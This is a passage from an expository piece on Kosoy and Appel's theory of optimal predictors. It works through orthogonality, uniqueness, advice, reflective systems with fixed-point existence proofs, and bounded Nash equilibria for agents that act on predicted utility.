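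The forecaster has all the information it needs, since $g(x)$ determines $x$. But Goldreich and Levin proved that no polynomial-time program guesses the bit correctly with probability noticeably above one half. Kosoy and Appel conclude that the constant forecast 1/2 is optimal. Its squared error is 1/4 on every input, whereas a program that always forecasts either 0 or 1 would have an average squared error of about 1/2.

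The proof turns any better forecaster into a guesser. Suppose a program's average squared error were 0.24. A guesser that guesses 1 with probability $q$ when the program forecasts $q$ is wrong with probability equal to the distance between $q$ and the true bit. The average distance is at most the square root of the average squared distance, which is about 0.49 here, so the guesser would be right at least 51 percent of the time. The theorem rules this out for large $k$.

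A forecast can therefore be optimal and give its user no information about the answer. The definition requires only that no other predictor of the same class does noticeably better. How accurate the forecast is depends on the problem and the time allowed. Kosoy and Appel's theorem is about programs that run in time polynomial in $k$. With a time index, the constant 1/2 stays optimal only if the bit is also hard to predict within the larger time limits that the error class takes into account. The example also assumes that one-way functions exist, which is standard in cryptography but unproven.

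### Time budgets and the average over $j$

An optimal predictor is easy to specify if its advice can be the program that makes the forecast. In *Improved error space for universal optimal predictor schemes*, Kosoy (2015) sets the advice for each $k$ and $j$ to the program of at most $\log j$ bits that has the lowest squared error when run for $j$ steps. The predictor runs this program on the input and returns the result. When $j$ is about a million, for example, the advice is the best program of at most 20 bits.

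At time index $j$, any rival's code and advice form a program that may be longer than $\log j$ bits and may need more than $j$ steps. But the program fits within the limits at some larger index $p(k,j)$, where $p$ is a polynomial. From that index on, Kosoy's predictor does at least as well as the rival did at $j$. The definition compares them at the same index, where the predictor may still do worse, but Kosoy chose the error class so that this difference would not matter.

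Her solution is to measure time by $\log\log j$. Squaring $j$ adds 1 to $\log\log j$, and raising $j$ to any fixed power adds a constant. The largest time index she considers depends on a resource function $\varphi$, which grows without bound but may grow very slowly:

$$t_\varphi(k) = \big\lfloor 2^{(\log k)^{\varphi(k)}} \big\rfloor.$$

If $\varphi$ were constant, $t_\varphi$ would be a quasi-polynomial bound. Since $\varphi$ keeps growing, $t_\varphi$ eventually exceeds every such bound. Taking logarithms twice gives $\log\log t_\varphi(k) = \varphi(k)\log\log k$, apart from rounding. For example, when $k$ is 65,536, $\log k$ is 16 and $\log\log k$ is 4. If $\varphi(k) = 1.5$, then $t_\varphi(k)$ is $2^{64}$, whose double logarithm is 6, or 1.5 times 4.

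Kosoy then averages errors over all time indices from 2 up to $t_\varphi(k)$, with weights

$$\lambda^k_\varphi(j) = \frac{\log\log(j+1) - \log\log j}{\log\log t_\varphi(k)}.$$

The weights sum to 1 because $\log\log 2 = 0$. In the numerical example, the ranges 2 to 4, 4 to 16, 16 to 256, 256 to 65,536, 65,536 to $2^{32}$, and $2^{32}$ to $2^{64}$ each carry one sixth of the weight. A bounded function $\delta$ belongs to the error class if its weighted average tends to zero fast enough, for $\varphi$ and for every smaller resource function. In the 2015 post, the average has to shrink faster than some positive power of $1/\varphi(k)$. Kosoy's later results on games require it to be at most a constant times $1/\varphi(k)$. The players in those games pick their time index at random with these same weights, so a guarantee on average is enough.

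The lag now has little effect on the average error. Suppose a predictor's squared error is between 0 and 1 at every index. Replacing its error at each $j$ with its error at $j^2$ shifts the error curve by one unit on the double-logarithmic scale, which is six units long here. The two averages cover the same range except for one unit at each end, so they differ by at most one sixth. A lag polynomial in both $k$ and $j$ shifts the curve by about $\log\log k$ plus a constant. The whole scale has length $\varphi(k)\log\log k$, so the lag changes the average by roughly $1/\varphi(k)$ at most.

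This makes the guarantee weaker than the phrase "polynomial time" suggests. The time indices up to $k$ carry only a share $1/\varphi(k)$ of the weight, and this share tends to zero. The share carried by the indices up to any fixed power of $k$ also tends to zero, so an optimal predictor may do badly at all of them. Kosoy and Appel show that, under a closely related error class, a function computable in quasi-polynomial time counts as completely predictable.

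The guarantee also improves very slowly. Leaving constants aside, an error of 0.1 requires $\varphi(k) = 10$. Keeping $t_\varphi(k)$ below $2^k$ then requires $\log k > 10 \log\log k$, which for large inputs first holds at about $2^{59}$ bits. A predictor may do much better in practice, but the theorem doesn't imply that it will.

### No test correlates with the error

Suppose a forecaster gives every number not divisible by 2, 3 or 5 a 20 percent chance of being prime. About one in seven of these numbers is divisible by 7 and so, apart from 7 itself, not prime. A simple test can identify the multiples of 7, and lowering the forecast from 0.2 to 0 for them reduces the average squared error by $0.04/7$, or about 0.006, so the original forecast was not optimal.

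The orthogonality lemma generalizes this. A test $S$ is a bounded program of the same class that reads the input and the forecast and returns a number within fixed bounds. If $P$ is optimal, the average of $(P-f)S$ is close to zero for every such test. Kosoy and Appel describe this as a game in which an adversary sees the forecast and tries to predict whether it is too high or too low, and no adversary with the same resources can succeed noticeably.

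To see why, let $c$ be the average of $(P-f)S$, and suppose that $S$ stays between −1 and 1. Correct the forecast by a small multiple $t$ of the test:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(P - tS - f)^2\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[(P-f)^2\big] - 2tc + t^2\,\mathbb{E}[S^2].$$

With $t = c$, the squared error falls by at least $c^2$. But the corrected forecaster is one of $P$'s rivals, so it can improve on $P$ by at most $\delta$, and therefore $|c| \le \sqrt{\delta}$. For example, if no rival improves on $P$ by more than 0.0001, no test correlates with the error by more than 0.01. The corrected forecaster's advice gives it a suitable $t$ for each $k$ and $j$. This takes only a few bits, because only the sign and rough size of $t$ matter.

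The converse holds too, without any loss. For any rival $Q$,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(Q-f)^2\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[(P-f)^2\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[(Q-P)^2\big] + 2\,\mathbb{E}\big[(Q-P)(P-f)\big].$$

If no test correlates with $P$'s error, the last term is close to zero, because $Q-P$ is a test. The middle term can't be negative, so $Q$ can't be noticeably better than $P$. In geometric terms, $P$ is the point nearest to $f$ among the functions that bounded programs can compute, and the line from $P$ to $f$ is perpendicular to all of them.

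Optimal forecasts are also calibrated, since a test can pick out the inputs whose forecast falls in a given range. When an optimal predictor gives a chance of 70 to 80 percent, the answer is yes about 70 to 80 percent of the time. Kosoy and Appel prove this up to an error of $\sqrt{\varepsilon/\alpha}$, where $\varepsilon$ is in the error class and $\alpha$ is the probability that the forecast falls in the range. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.0001 and only one input in a hundred falls in the range, the frequency of yes answers can still be off by 0.1.

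### Two optimal predictors nearly agree

An estimation problem can have many optimal predictors, but they all make nearly the same forecasts. Suppose two of them always differed by 0.2. A program that ran both and returned the midpoint would have a squared error 0.01 below the average of theirs, because squaring penalizes a large error more than two errors half its size. For large $k$, the two predictors could not then both be optimal.

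Kosoy and Appel prove the uniqueness theorem from orthogonality. Let $P$ and $Q$ be the two predictors. A bounded program can run both, so their difference is a test. The averages of $(P-f)(P-Q)$ and $(Q-f)(P-Q)$ are therefore both close to zero. Subtracting them cancels $f$, so the average of $(P-Q)^2$ is also close to zero. The same argument applies to two runs of one predictor with fresh coin flips, so an optimal predictor's forecast varies little from run to run.

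The theorem is about averages, so the two predictors can still disagree about rare inputs, and they can differ by any amount on inputs that never occur. This could be a problem for a decision maker who asks what would happen under a condition that turns out to be false. Kosoy and Appel show that if two predictors are optimal for the inputs satisfying some condition, they also nearly agree on the other inputs, provided that no bounded program can come close to ruling the condition out on any particular input. This is because a large disagreement on the other inputs would help a program tell which inputs satisfy the condition.

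Two reflective oracles can both satisfy the reflection conditions and still give different answers about the same program. The uniqueness theorem rules this out for optimal predictors only when $f$ is fixed. If $f$ depends on the players' predictors, a different set of predictors may produce a different $f$, and each set can be optimal for the $f$ it produces.

### What advice hides

Kosoy's general construction works for every estimation problem, even when no program can compute $f$. For example, let $f(x)$ be 1 for every input of size $k$ if the $k$-th program eventually halts, and 0 if it doesn't. A program given one bit of advice per problem size can forecast $f$ perfectly in almost no time. But no program can compute that bit for every $k$, because doing so would solve the halting problem.

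Kosoy and Appel call such predictors "semi-realistic" because the predictors answer quickly once they have their advice. But we can treat the advice as precomputed only if some program could compute it. No program could do so in the halting example, so the predictor's short running time is no evidence that anyone could build it.

Allowing more advice also makes the rival programs stronger, because the advice may contain useful answers. Optimality among programs with long advice is therefore a stronger guarantee, though the predictor itself may be less realistic. The best case would be a predictor that uses no advice but does as well as any rival with advice.

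### Optimal predictors without advice

Such predictors exist for problems that Kosoy and Appel call samplable. A problem is samplable if an efficient program can generate random inputs together with their answers, or at least with estimates that are right on average. For example, a program that multiplies two large primes knows the factors of the product, even if it can't factor large numbers. Predicting the bit hidden by a one-way function is also samplable, because a program can draw $x$ and $y$ first and then compute both $g(x)$ and the answer.

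The predictor learns from examples. It generates on the order of $(\log j)^2$ inputs with their answers, runs every program of at most about $\log j$ bits on them for $j$ steps each, and picks the program with the lowest average squared error. Then it runs that program on the input whose answer it has to forecast. There are only about $2j$ candidate programs, so the search takes polynomial time. The predictor uses the same advice as the program that generates the examples. If that program needs no advice, neither does the predictor, and it is still optimal against predictors with advice of logarithmic length.

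Any single program's average error on the examples is probably close to its true error. Since the number of candidates is limited, this is probably true of all of them together, so the program that does best on the examples is nearly the best overall. In Kosoy and Appel's proof, the resulting loss is about $2/\sqrt{\log j}$. For a yes-or-no question and $j = 2^{20}$, the predictor uses 800 examples, and the bound is about 0.45. That is too loose to be useful, because always forecasting 1/2 gives a squared error of 0.25. More examples would tighten the bound, but the search would still run through a million or more programs to find one of at most 20 bits.

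Other problems have no optimal predictor without advice. Kosoy and Appel first observe that a predictor that is optimal among advice-free programs is also optimal against rivals with advice of constant length. There are only finitely many such advice strings, and a rival that always used the same one could build it into its code. Now suppose that, as in the halting example, the answer is yes or no and depends only on $k$. A rival with one bit of advice can then always be right, so an optimal predictor must be almost always right too. If no advice-free program is that accurate, the problem has no optimal advice-free predictor.

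The same reasoning makes an advice-free optimal predictor unlikely for NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check but may be hard to find. For NP problems with samplable inputs, a program can generate the questions but not necessarily the answers. Kosoy and Appel show that a general advice-free optimal predictor cannot exist if some NP problem whose answer depends only on $k$ is too hard for randomized programs that run in quasi-polynomial time. Logarithmic advice is always enough, but they leave open whether constant-length advice is enough.

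All these existence results assume that $f$ is fixed before anyone chooses a predictor. For functions that depend on the predictors themselves, Kosoy and Appel mention a separate construction, which uses a fixed-point theorem and random advice.

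## Predictors that forecast one another, and when they exist

An optimal predictor exists for every fixed function, but a player in a game has to predict a function that depends on the other players' forecasts, and those forecasts depend on its own. Changing one predictor can therefore change what all of them have to predict.

### Why picking the best program fails

For a fixed function $f$, the advice can be the short program that predicts $f$ best, as in the post *predictor schemes with logarithmic advice*. But choosing that program requires knowing $f$. If $f$ depends on which program is chosen, this definition of the advice is circular.

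Suppose two predictors each make a single forecast between 0 and 1. The first must predict a function that equals 1 if the second predictor's forecast is at least 1/2, and 0 otherwise. The second must predict a function that equals 1 if the first predictor's forecast is below 1/2, and 0 otherwise.

If both predictors forecast 1, the copying function is 1 and the inverting function is 0, so the second forecast is wrong. Correcting it to 0 changes the copying function to 0, which makes the first forecast wrong. Correcting the first forecast to 0 changes the inverting function to 1, and two more corrections return both forecasts to 1. For any pair of forecasts, at least one is on the wrong side of 1/2 and has a squared error of at least 1/4, while a rival given the right answer as advice would make no error.

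Choosing the two forecasts together to minimize their combined error does not help either. The lowest combined error is 1/4, which the predictors reach, for example, by forecasting 1 and 1/2. The inverting function is then 0, so the second predictor is still far worse than a rival that forecasts 0.

### Reflective systems

In *Reflection with optimal predictors*, Kosoy describes such situations as reflective systems, which are triples $(\Sigma, f, \mu)$. $\Sigma$ is a finite or infinite set with one label for each function to be predicted. For each label $n$ and problem size $k$, $\mu_n^k$ is a probability distribution over inputs. The function $f_n(x, \pi)$ maps an input $x$ and a complete list $\pi$ of the predictors' programs to a number between 0 and 1, and it must be continuous in $\pi$. For every label, problem size and time index, $\pi$ contains the text of a program, with its advice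 already written in, and the number of coins the program flips.

The functions may depend on the programs' text as well as their outputs, and they don't have to be computable. In a game, there is one label per player, and $f_n$ gives the expected counterfactual utility of that player's actions. Kosoy also has in mind agents that build successors and have to reason about what they will do.

Now put a collection $P$ of predictors in place and let their advice be random. For each label, problem size and time index there is a distribution over advice strings of logarithmic length. Draw all the strings independently, write them into the programs, and call the resulting list $P[a]$. The function that $P_n$ has to predict is the average over these draws:

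$$R[P]_n(x) = \mathbb{E}_a\big[f_n(x, P[a])\big].$$

$P$ is an optimal predictor system if every $P_n$ is an optimal predictor for $R[P]_n$ under the distribution $\mu_n$.

A rival to $P_n$ must predict the same function, $R[P]_n$, even though that function might change if the rival replaced $P_n$. A predictor therefore gets no credit for making its own function easier to predict. The definition of Nash equilibrium similarly holds the other players' strategies fixed.

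### What continuity demands

Two lists of programs count as close if they have identical entries for many labels, problem sizes and time indices. Entries are texts and whole numbers, so two entries either match or differ, with no degrees of closeness. Continuity means that for any list and any margin of error, some finite set of entries determines the value of $f_n$ to within that margin, whatever the other entries are.

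A function that depends on only finitely many programs meets this condition automatically, no matter how it uses them. A player might, for instance, take the action with the highest predicted utility. If the forecasts for two actions are 0.500 and 0.501, a change of 0.002 in one of them can reverse the choice, so the choice is not a continuous function of the forecasts. It is still continuous in the sense the definition requires, because a different forecast requires a different program, and programs form a discrete set, so they can't change by arbitrarily small amounts. The rounded functions in the example are continuous for the same reason.

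A function that equals 1 if a predictor's forecasts exceed 1/2 at every time index, and 0 otherwise, would violate the condition. No matter how many forecasts above 1/2 one has checked, the next could be 1/2 or lower, which would make the function's value 0.

### A fixed point among distributions over programs

By Kosoy's general existence theorem, every reflective system has an optimal predictor system with random advice of logarithmic length. For every resource function $\varphi$, a rival's advantage, averaged over time indices with the double-logarithmic weights, shrinks faster than $\varphi(k)^{-c}$ for every $c$ below 1.

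The proof begins by limiting the programs available at each time index. At index $j$, the candidates are the first $j$ bit strings, with shorter strings first. For $j = 7$ these are the empty string and all strings of one or two bits. The probability distributions over $j$ candidates form a compact convex set, which is a triangle when $j = 3$. Choosing one distribution for each label, problem size and time index gives a point $\vartheta$ in an infinite product of such sets. This product is convex, and it is compact by Tychonoff's theorem.

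Suppose that everyone's programs come from $\vartheta$, and that one forecaster, with label $n$, picks its program from some distribution $\zeta$ over its candidates. Its expected loss is

$$L_n^{kj}(\vartheta, \zeta) = \mathbb{E}\big[(\mathrm{ev}^j(q,x,y) - f_n(x,\pi))^2\big],$$

where $\mathrm{ev}^j(q,x,y)$ is the output of program $q$ after $j$ steps on the input $x$ and the coin flips $y$. The program $q$ comes from $\zeta$ and the list $\pi$ from $\vartheta$, and the draws are independent. If $f_n$ depends on its own predictor, the list contains a separate draw of that predictor's program, so the forecaster can't affect the function by its choice of $q$.

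Kosoy then maps each $\vartheta$ to the set of all points whose coordinates are all loss-minimizing distributions. This map has a fixed point by the Kakutani-Glicksberg-Fan theorem, an infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's theorem with the same conditions. The sets are nonempty because the loss is continuous in $\zeta$ and the set of candidate distributions is compact, so a minimum exists. They are convex because the loss is linear in $\zeta$.

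A closed graph requires that the loss also be continuous in $\vartheta$. If $f_n$ depends on finitely many programs, its average is a polynomial in their probabilities, so the average changes gradually even if the value of $f_n$ jumps when one program replaces another. The continuity condition extends this to functions that depend on infinitely many programs, since finitely many of them always determine the value closely enough. When there are infinitely many inputs $x$, Kosoy approximates the loss with sums over finite sets of inputs.

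If no function depends on its own predictor, a fixed point is a Nash equilibrium of a game with infinitely many players, one for each label, problem size and time index. Each player chooses a program, and its loss is the program's squared error.

### Copy and invert

To see what a fixed point looks like, let each predictor in the copy-and-invert example choose among five programs, each of which always outputs one of the values 0, 1/4, 1/2, 3/4 and 1. Let $a$ be the probability that the first predictor forecasts at least 1/2, and $b$ the probability that the second does. The copying function has average value $b$, and the inverting function has average value $1-a$. Each predictor does best by choosing the available forecast closest to the average value of the function it predicts.

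The midpoint of 1/4 and 1/2 is 3/8. If $b$ were above 3/8, the first predictor would always forecast at least 1/2, so $a$ would be 1. The inverting function would then always be 0, the second predictor would forecast 0, and $b$ would be 0, a contradiction. If $b$ were below 3/8, the first predictor would never forecast 1/2 or more, the inverting function would always be 1, and $b$ would be 1, also a contradiction. So $b = 3/8$, and the first predictor is indifferent between forecasting 1/4 and 1/2. Because $b$ is neither 0 nor 1, the second predictor must also be indifferent between these two, so $1-a = 3/8$ and $a = 5/8$.

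| | Forecasts 1/4 with probability | Forecasts 1/2 with probability | Average value to be predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First predictor (copying function)** | 3/8 | 5/8 | 3/8 |
| **Second predictor (inverting function)** | 5/8 | 3/8 | 3/8 |

If the available forecasts are 0.01 apart instead of 0.25, the predictors choose between 0.49 and 0.50, and both functions average 0.495. As the spacing shrinks, all forecasts approach 1/2. The advice must still be random, but it only determines which side of the threshold a forecast falls on.

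### From the fixed point to optimality

Each predictor in Kosoy's system runs the program in its advice, as the predictor for a fixed function does, but the advice now comes from the fixed point. The proof still needs two steps, because the fixed point minimizes a different error from the one in the definition of optimality, and minimizes it only among the candidates at each time index.

The loss compares a forecast with $f_n(x,\pi)$ for one particular list of programs, whereas optimality concerns the average $R[P]_n(x)$. Since the forecaster's program and the list are independent draws,

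$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\mathrm{ev}^j(q,x,y) - f_n(x,\pi))^2\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[(\mathrm{ev}^j(q,x,y) - R[P]_n(x))^2\big] + \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Var}_\pi f_n(x,\pi)\big].$$

The last term doesn't depend on the forecaster, so it cancels when we compare the predictor with a rival. The copying function, for instance, is 1 with probability 3/8, so its variance is 15/64. Forecasts of 1/4 and 1/2 both miss the average by 1/8, so each has an expected loss of 1/64 + 15/64 = 1/4. A forecast of 0 misses the average by 3/8, so its expected loss is 9/64 + 15/64 = 3/8.

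The other step deals with rivals that are too long or too slow to become candidates until after index $j$. The same delay occurs in the construction for a fixed function, and averaging over the double-logarithmic scale handles it in both cases.

The predictors can therefore be optimal even though none of them has time to simulate the others. A predictor at a small time index may have to predict a function that depends on programs that run far longer than it can. Its advice contains the information it needs, and the fixed point determines the distribution of advice for the whole system at once.

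### Why the advice is random

Kosoy shows that a predictor of a fixed function doesn't need random advice, because it can always use the best of the strings it might receive. This can fail in a reflective system, because fixing one predictor's advice changes what another has to predict. Suppose the first predictor in the example with five programs always forecasts 1/2 instead of doing so five times in eight. Its expected loss stays the same as long as the second predictor doesn't change. But the inverting function is now always 0, and the second predictor, which forecasts 1/4 or 1/2, is no longer optimal.

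The example also rules out fixed advice asymptotically, if the two functions round the weighted average of a predictor's forecasts over all time indices up to $t_\varphi(k)$. A function that depended on a single index would not work, because an optimal predictor may fail at one index. With fixed advice, at every problem size one of the two averages is on the wrong side of 1/2, so its predictor's average squared error is at least 1/4, while a rival with one bit of advice has no error.

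Coin flips don't always solve this problem, because the functions receive each program's text before the program flips any coins. A function can average a program's forecast over the coin flips and then round the average, which gives a single fixed value for that program. Random advice, however, is already in the text that the function receives, so different draws can lead to different values.

*Reflection with optimal predictors* notes that a program can replace random advice of logarithmic length with fixed advice of polynomial length, up to a small rounding error. For example, if two strings have probabilities 3/8 and 5/8, the fixed advice could list the first three times and the second five times, and the program could flip three coins to pick an entry. This works for a fixed function. But in a reflective system, the functions would receive the whole list instead of the string drawn from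 it, and a function that averages before rounding would again have a definite value.

Some circular systems don't need random advice. If the copying and inverting functions didn't round, both predictors could forecast 1/2 and make no error. Kosoy proves that fixed advice is enough for a class of systems with finitely many functions whose values change only a little when the forecasts change a little.

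### What the existence theorem leaves open

The theorem gives no method for finding the fixed point. For a fixed function, a predictor can search for its own program if it can efficiently generate inputs with their answers. In a reflective system, producing the answers may require running the other predictors. If they search in the same way, every example starts new searches that need their own examples, and the predictors again simulate one another endlessly. Knowing the right distributions over advice would stop this regress, but the search is supposed to find those distributions.

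There may also be many optimal predictor systems. Suppose that two functions copy each other's predictors without rounding. If both predictors forecast 0.2, both functions equal 0.2 and neither predictor makes an error. The same is true if both forecast any other single number from 0 to 1 that a program can output. The uniqueness theorem of Kosoy and Appel applies only within each system, so it doesn't determine which system the predictors will form.

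This becomes a problem when separate agents prepare their own advice. They draw their advice strings independently, so they don't need to share a string, but the distributions they draw from must belong to the same system. If one agent takes its advice from the system in which both forecast 0.2 and the other from the one in which both forecast 0.9, each is wrong by 0.7, a squared error of 0.49, even if each did its own precomputation perfectly. The theorem proves only that a matching set of distributions exists and doesn't cover how the agents would come to have it.

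## Bounded Nash equilibrium for agents that maximize predicted utility

An optimal predictor system gives every player forecasts that no program with the same resources can noticeably improve on. To play a game, they also need a rule for acting on these forecasts. In *Implementing CDT with optimal predictor systems*, Kosoy starts with the obvious rule of taking the action with the highest predicted utility. She shows that players who follow it reach a bounded Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player can gain more than a vanishing amount by switching to another strategy from a stated resource class.

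### Games with an input

Matching pennies is too small to strain any computer. To make computing power matter, Kosoy defines a distributional game, which consists of:

- a probability distribution $\mu^k$ over inputs for each problem size $k$,
- a finite set of players, each with a finite set of actions,
- a utility function $u_i$ for each player $i$, which assigns a number from 0 to 1 to every input and combination of actions.

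All players see the same input $x$. Each $x$ defines an ordinary normal-form game, but Kosoy treats the whole family as one game, in which a strategy is a function from inputs to actions and its payoff is an average over the inputs.

Two drivers might each choose between a northern and a southern route, with a road map as the input $x$. As $k$ grows, the maps get larger and the travel times harder to compute, but each driver still has two actions. Kosoy keeps the numbers of players and actions constant in this way, so all the difficulty comes from how the payoffs depend on $x$.

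She calls these games transparent because each player has a model of the others, in the form of its predictor.

### From forecasts to a reflective system

A player's predictor takes an input $x$ and one of the player's actions $a$, and forecasts the utility of $a$. To choose an action on input $x$, player $i$ first draws a time index $j$ below $t_{\varphi_i}(k)$ with the double-logarithmic weights, where $\varphi_i$ is the player's resource function. The player then draws an advice string and some coin flips, uses these same draws to forecast the utility of every action, and takes the action with the highest forecast, breaking ties uniformly at random.

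Given a list $\pi$ of everyone's programs, with the advice already written in, these steps determine a mixed action for each player:

$$s_i(x,\pi)[a] = \mathbb{E}_{j,y}\left[\frac{\mathbf{1}[a \in M_i]}{|M_i|}\right].$$

$M_i$ is the set of actions with the highest forecast at time index $j$ with coin flips $y$, and $\mathbf{1}[a \in M_i]$ is 1 if $a$ belongs to it and 0 otherwise. The function that player $i$'s predictor has to forecast is

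$$f_i((x,a),\pi) = \mathbb{E}\big[u_i(x, a, s_{-i}(x,\pi))\big],$$

where $s_{-i}$ stands for the other players' mixed actions, drawn independently. This is the expected utility of $a$ under the causal counterfactual.

These functions, one per player, form a reflective system. They satisfy the continuity condition because $s_i$ depends only on the programs for the finitely many time indices below $t_{\varphi_i}(k)$. The general existence theorem therefore implies that the system has an optimal predictor system. Given these predictors, averaging over the random advice gives each player a fixed mixed action $s_i(x)$ for every input. These mixed actions are independent, as Nash equilibrium requires, because the players draw their advice independently.

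To score each predictor, Kosoy draws $x$ from $\mu^k$ and the action uniformly from the player's actions. Uniform sampling gives every action equal weight, including those the player never takes. If she had sampled from the actions players actually take, a predictor could be badly wrong about an action its player never chose, and the player might avoid a good action forever because of a bad forecast.

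### Why the highest forecast is not too high

The option with the highest of several noisy estimates usually turns out to be worth less than its estimate, which is often called the optimizer's curse. Suppose that two actions are both worth 0.5, and that the forecast for each is 0.4 or 0.6 with equal probability, independently of the other. With probability 3/4, at least one forecast is 0.6, so the highest forecast averages 0.55 even though the action is worth only 0.5. If a third action reliably earned 0.53, a player that trusted these forecasts would often pass it up for an action worth 0.5.

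Optimal predictors do not have this bias, and Kosoy's Theorem 1 depends on that. The theorem is about a single decision maker. For each action $a$ in a finite set, let $f_a(x)$ be the action's true expected utility on input $x$, and let $P_a$ be an optimal predictor for $f_a$. Let $M$ be the maximizer, which picks an action with the highest forecast, and let $A$ be any rival program of the same class that picks an action in some other way. Then

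$$\mathbb{E}[f_M] \ge \mathbb{E}[f_A] - \delta(k,j),$$

where $f_M$ and $f_A$ are the true utilities of the actions picked. The error $\delta$ is at most the square root of a function in the error class for which the predictors are optimal.

The proof first shows that, for any bounded method $B$ of picking an action, the forecast for the pick is right on average. The error of that forecast is

$$P_B - f_B = \sum_a \mathbf{1}[B = a]\,(P_a - f_a).$$

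A bounded program can compute each indicator $\mathbf{1}[B = a]$ by running $B$ and checking whether it picked $a$. The indicator is therefore a test, and by the orthogonality lemma no test correlates noticeably with an optimal predictor's error. Each term of the sum is thus close to zero on average, and so is the sum, because the number of terms is fixed.

The maximizer is itself a bounded method, since it only has to run the predictors and compare their outputs. The rest of the proof fits on one line:

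$$\mathbb{E}[f_M] \approx \mathbb{E}[P_M] \ge \mathbb{E}[P_A] \approx \mathbb{E}[f_A].$$

The two approximations come from applying the first step to the maximizer and to the rival. The middle inequality holds by definition, because the maximizer picks the option with the highest forecast.

Suppose there are two actions and no test correlates with either predictor's error by more than 0.01. Then the average forecast for a pick is off by at most 0.02. This error can affect both the maximizer's picks and the rival's, so the maximizer earns at most 0.04 less than the rival. The bound grows in proportion to the number of actions.

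The noisy forecasts in the example break the theorem's assumption. Their average squared error is 0.01. Now subtract 0.05 from whichever of the two forecasts is the pick. The average squared error falls to 0.00875, so the original forecasts were not optimal. The correction requires running both predictors to see which forecast is higher, but that is well within a bounded program's means. (Forecasting 0.5 every time would of course remove the error entirely. The correction works even for a program that has no idea what the true value is, only that it tends to overrate its picks.)

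Theorem 1 compares the maximizer with its rivals, not with the best possible choice. If no program in the class can predict the true values, the forecasts may be uninformative and the maximizer may do no better than chance, but then no rival will either. The forecast for the option it picks is also unbiased only on average. It can be far too high on half the inputs and far too low on the other half, provided that no bounded program can tell the halves apart.

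### From equal time to a smaller budget

In Theorem 1, the maximizer and the rival have the same time index $j$. In a distributional game, however, players draw $j$ at random, and a natural rival is a program with a fixed time limit. Corollary 1 compares a maximizer that draws $j$ at random with such a rival, still for a single decision maker.

Kosoy gives the rival a smaller resource function, $\varphi^{1-\epsilon}$, for some $\epsilon$ between 0 and 1. The rival may run for any fixed power of $t_{\varphi^{1-\epsilon}}(k)$ steps, and its advice may be as long as a constant times the logarithm of that number. For $\log k = 16$, $\varphi(k) = 2$ and $\epsilon = 1/2$, the maximizer's largest time index is

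$$2^{16^2} = 2^{256},$$

while the rival's budget is

$$2^{16^{\sqrt 2}} \approx 2^{50}.$$

The two figures, taken at a single problem size, can only suggest that the gap is more than polynomial, because the fifth power of $2^{50}$ is already $2^{250}$. But as $\varphi$ grows, $t_\varphi(k)$ eventually exceeds every fixed power of $t_{\varphi^{1-\epsilon}}(k)$.

The rival must have the smaller budget because the maximizer often draws a small time index. The double logarithm of $2^{256}$ is 8, and the weights are uniform on this scale, so half of the maximizer's draws have a double logarithm below 4. These time indices are at most 65,536, which is no more than the length of the input in bits, so the maximizer may not have enough time to match what the rival does in $2^{50}$ steps.

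To apply Theorem 1, Kosoy turns the rival into a program that has a time index as well. Below $t_{\varphi^{1-\epsilon}}(k)$ it takes some fixed action, and from there on it runs the original rival, which it now has time to do. Theorem 1 says that the maximizer does nearly as well as this modified rival at each index, and averaging over the indices gives the corollary. Two kinds of loss remain. The average of $\delta$ is of order $\varphi(k)^{-1/2}$. The other loss comes from the small indices, where the modified rival may do much worse than the original. Their share of the weight is

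$$\frac{\log\log t_{\varphi^{1-\epsilon}}(k)}{\log\log t_\varphi(k)} \approx \frac{\varphi(k)^{1-\epsilon}\log\log k}{\varphi(k)\log\log k} = \varphi(k)^{-\epsilon}.$$

A stronger rival therefore makes the guarantee weaker. For the same values of $\log k$ and $\varphi$:

| $\epsilon$ | Rival's budget | Share of the maximizer's draws below it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | about $2^{20}$ | 54% |
| 0.5 | about $2^{50}$ | 71% |
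| 0.1 | about $2^{177}$ | 93% |

Even in the first row, the corollary allows a loss of more than half of the largest possible payoff. The allowed share tends to zero as $\varphi$ grows, but more slowly for smaller $\epsilon$.

### The equilibrium inequality

Corollary 2 brings the other players back in. Let the players use an optimal predictor system for the game, and let $A$ be any strategy for player $i$ with resource function $\varphi_i^{1-\epsilon}$. Then there are positive constants $C$ and $c$ such that

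$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[u_i(x, s_i(x), s_{-i}(x))\big] \ge \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[u_i(x, A(x), s_{-i}(x))\big] - C\,\varphi_i(k)^{-c}.$$

The left side is what player $i$ earns, and the first term on the right is what it would earn by switching to $A$.

Once every predictor is fixed, the expected utility of each of player $i$'s actions is a fixed function of the input. Player $i$'s predictor is optimal for all of these functions together, and since the actions are equally likely in its test inputs, it is also optimal for each one separately, so Corollary 1 applies. The only other error comes from ties. For example, a program with finitely many coin flips can't choose each of three tied actions with probability exactly one third, but it can come as close as needed.

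Both sides of the inequality are averages over the inputs. A player can therefore satisfy it while doing badly on a rare input, or even on many common ones, as long as no other bounded strategy would choose better actions on enough of them.

The same $s_{-i}(x)$ appears on both sides, so the other players do not react when player $i$ switches to $A$, as in an ordinary Nash equilibrium. They may have made their forecasts assuming that player $i$ is a maximizer, and those forecasts could be wrong after the switch.

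In an ordinary Nash equilibrium, a player's strategy is compared with all strategies. Here, a strategy that draws time indices up to $t_{\varphi_i}(k)$ is compared only with strategies limited to powers of $t_{\varphi_i^{1-\epsilon}}(k)$, which leaves out some strategies that player $i$ could carry out with its own budget. Any $\epsilon$ above zero will do, so the limit can be set close to $\varphi_i$, but this makes the exponent $c$ smaller.

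The constants $C$ and $c$ do not depend on $k$, but $C$ may depend on the rival. So for each rival, the possible gain shrinks to zero as the problems grow, but the corollary doesn't give a single problem size beyond which every rival gains less than, say, 0.01.

When each problem size has only one possible input and the payoffs are always the same, a bounded Nash equilibrium comes down to an ordinary one in the limit. Taking one action every time is within any budget, and if no constant action would gain a player more than a small amount, no mixture of them would either. In matching pennies, let $p$ and $q$ be the two players' probabilities of heads. The most that the first player can gain by switching, plus the most that the second can gain, equals

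$$|p - \tfrac{1}{2}| + |q - \tfrac{1}{2}|.$$

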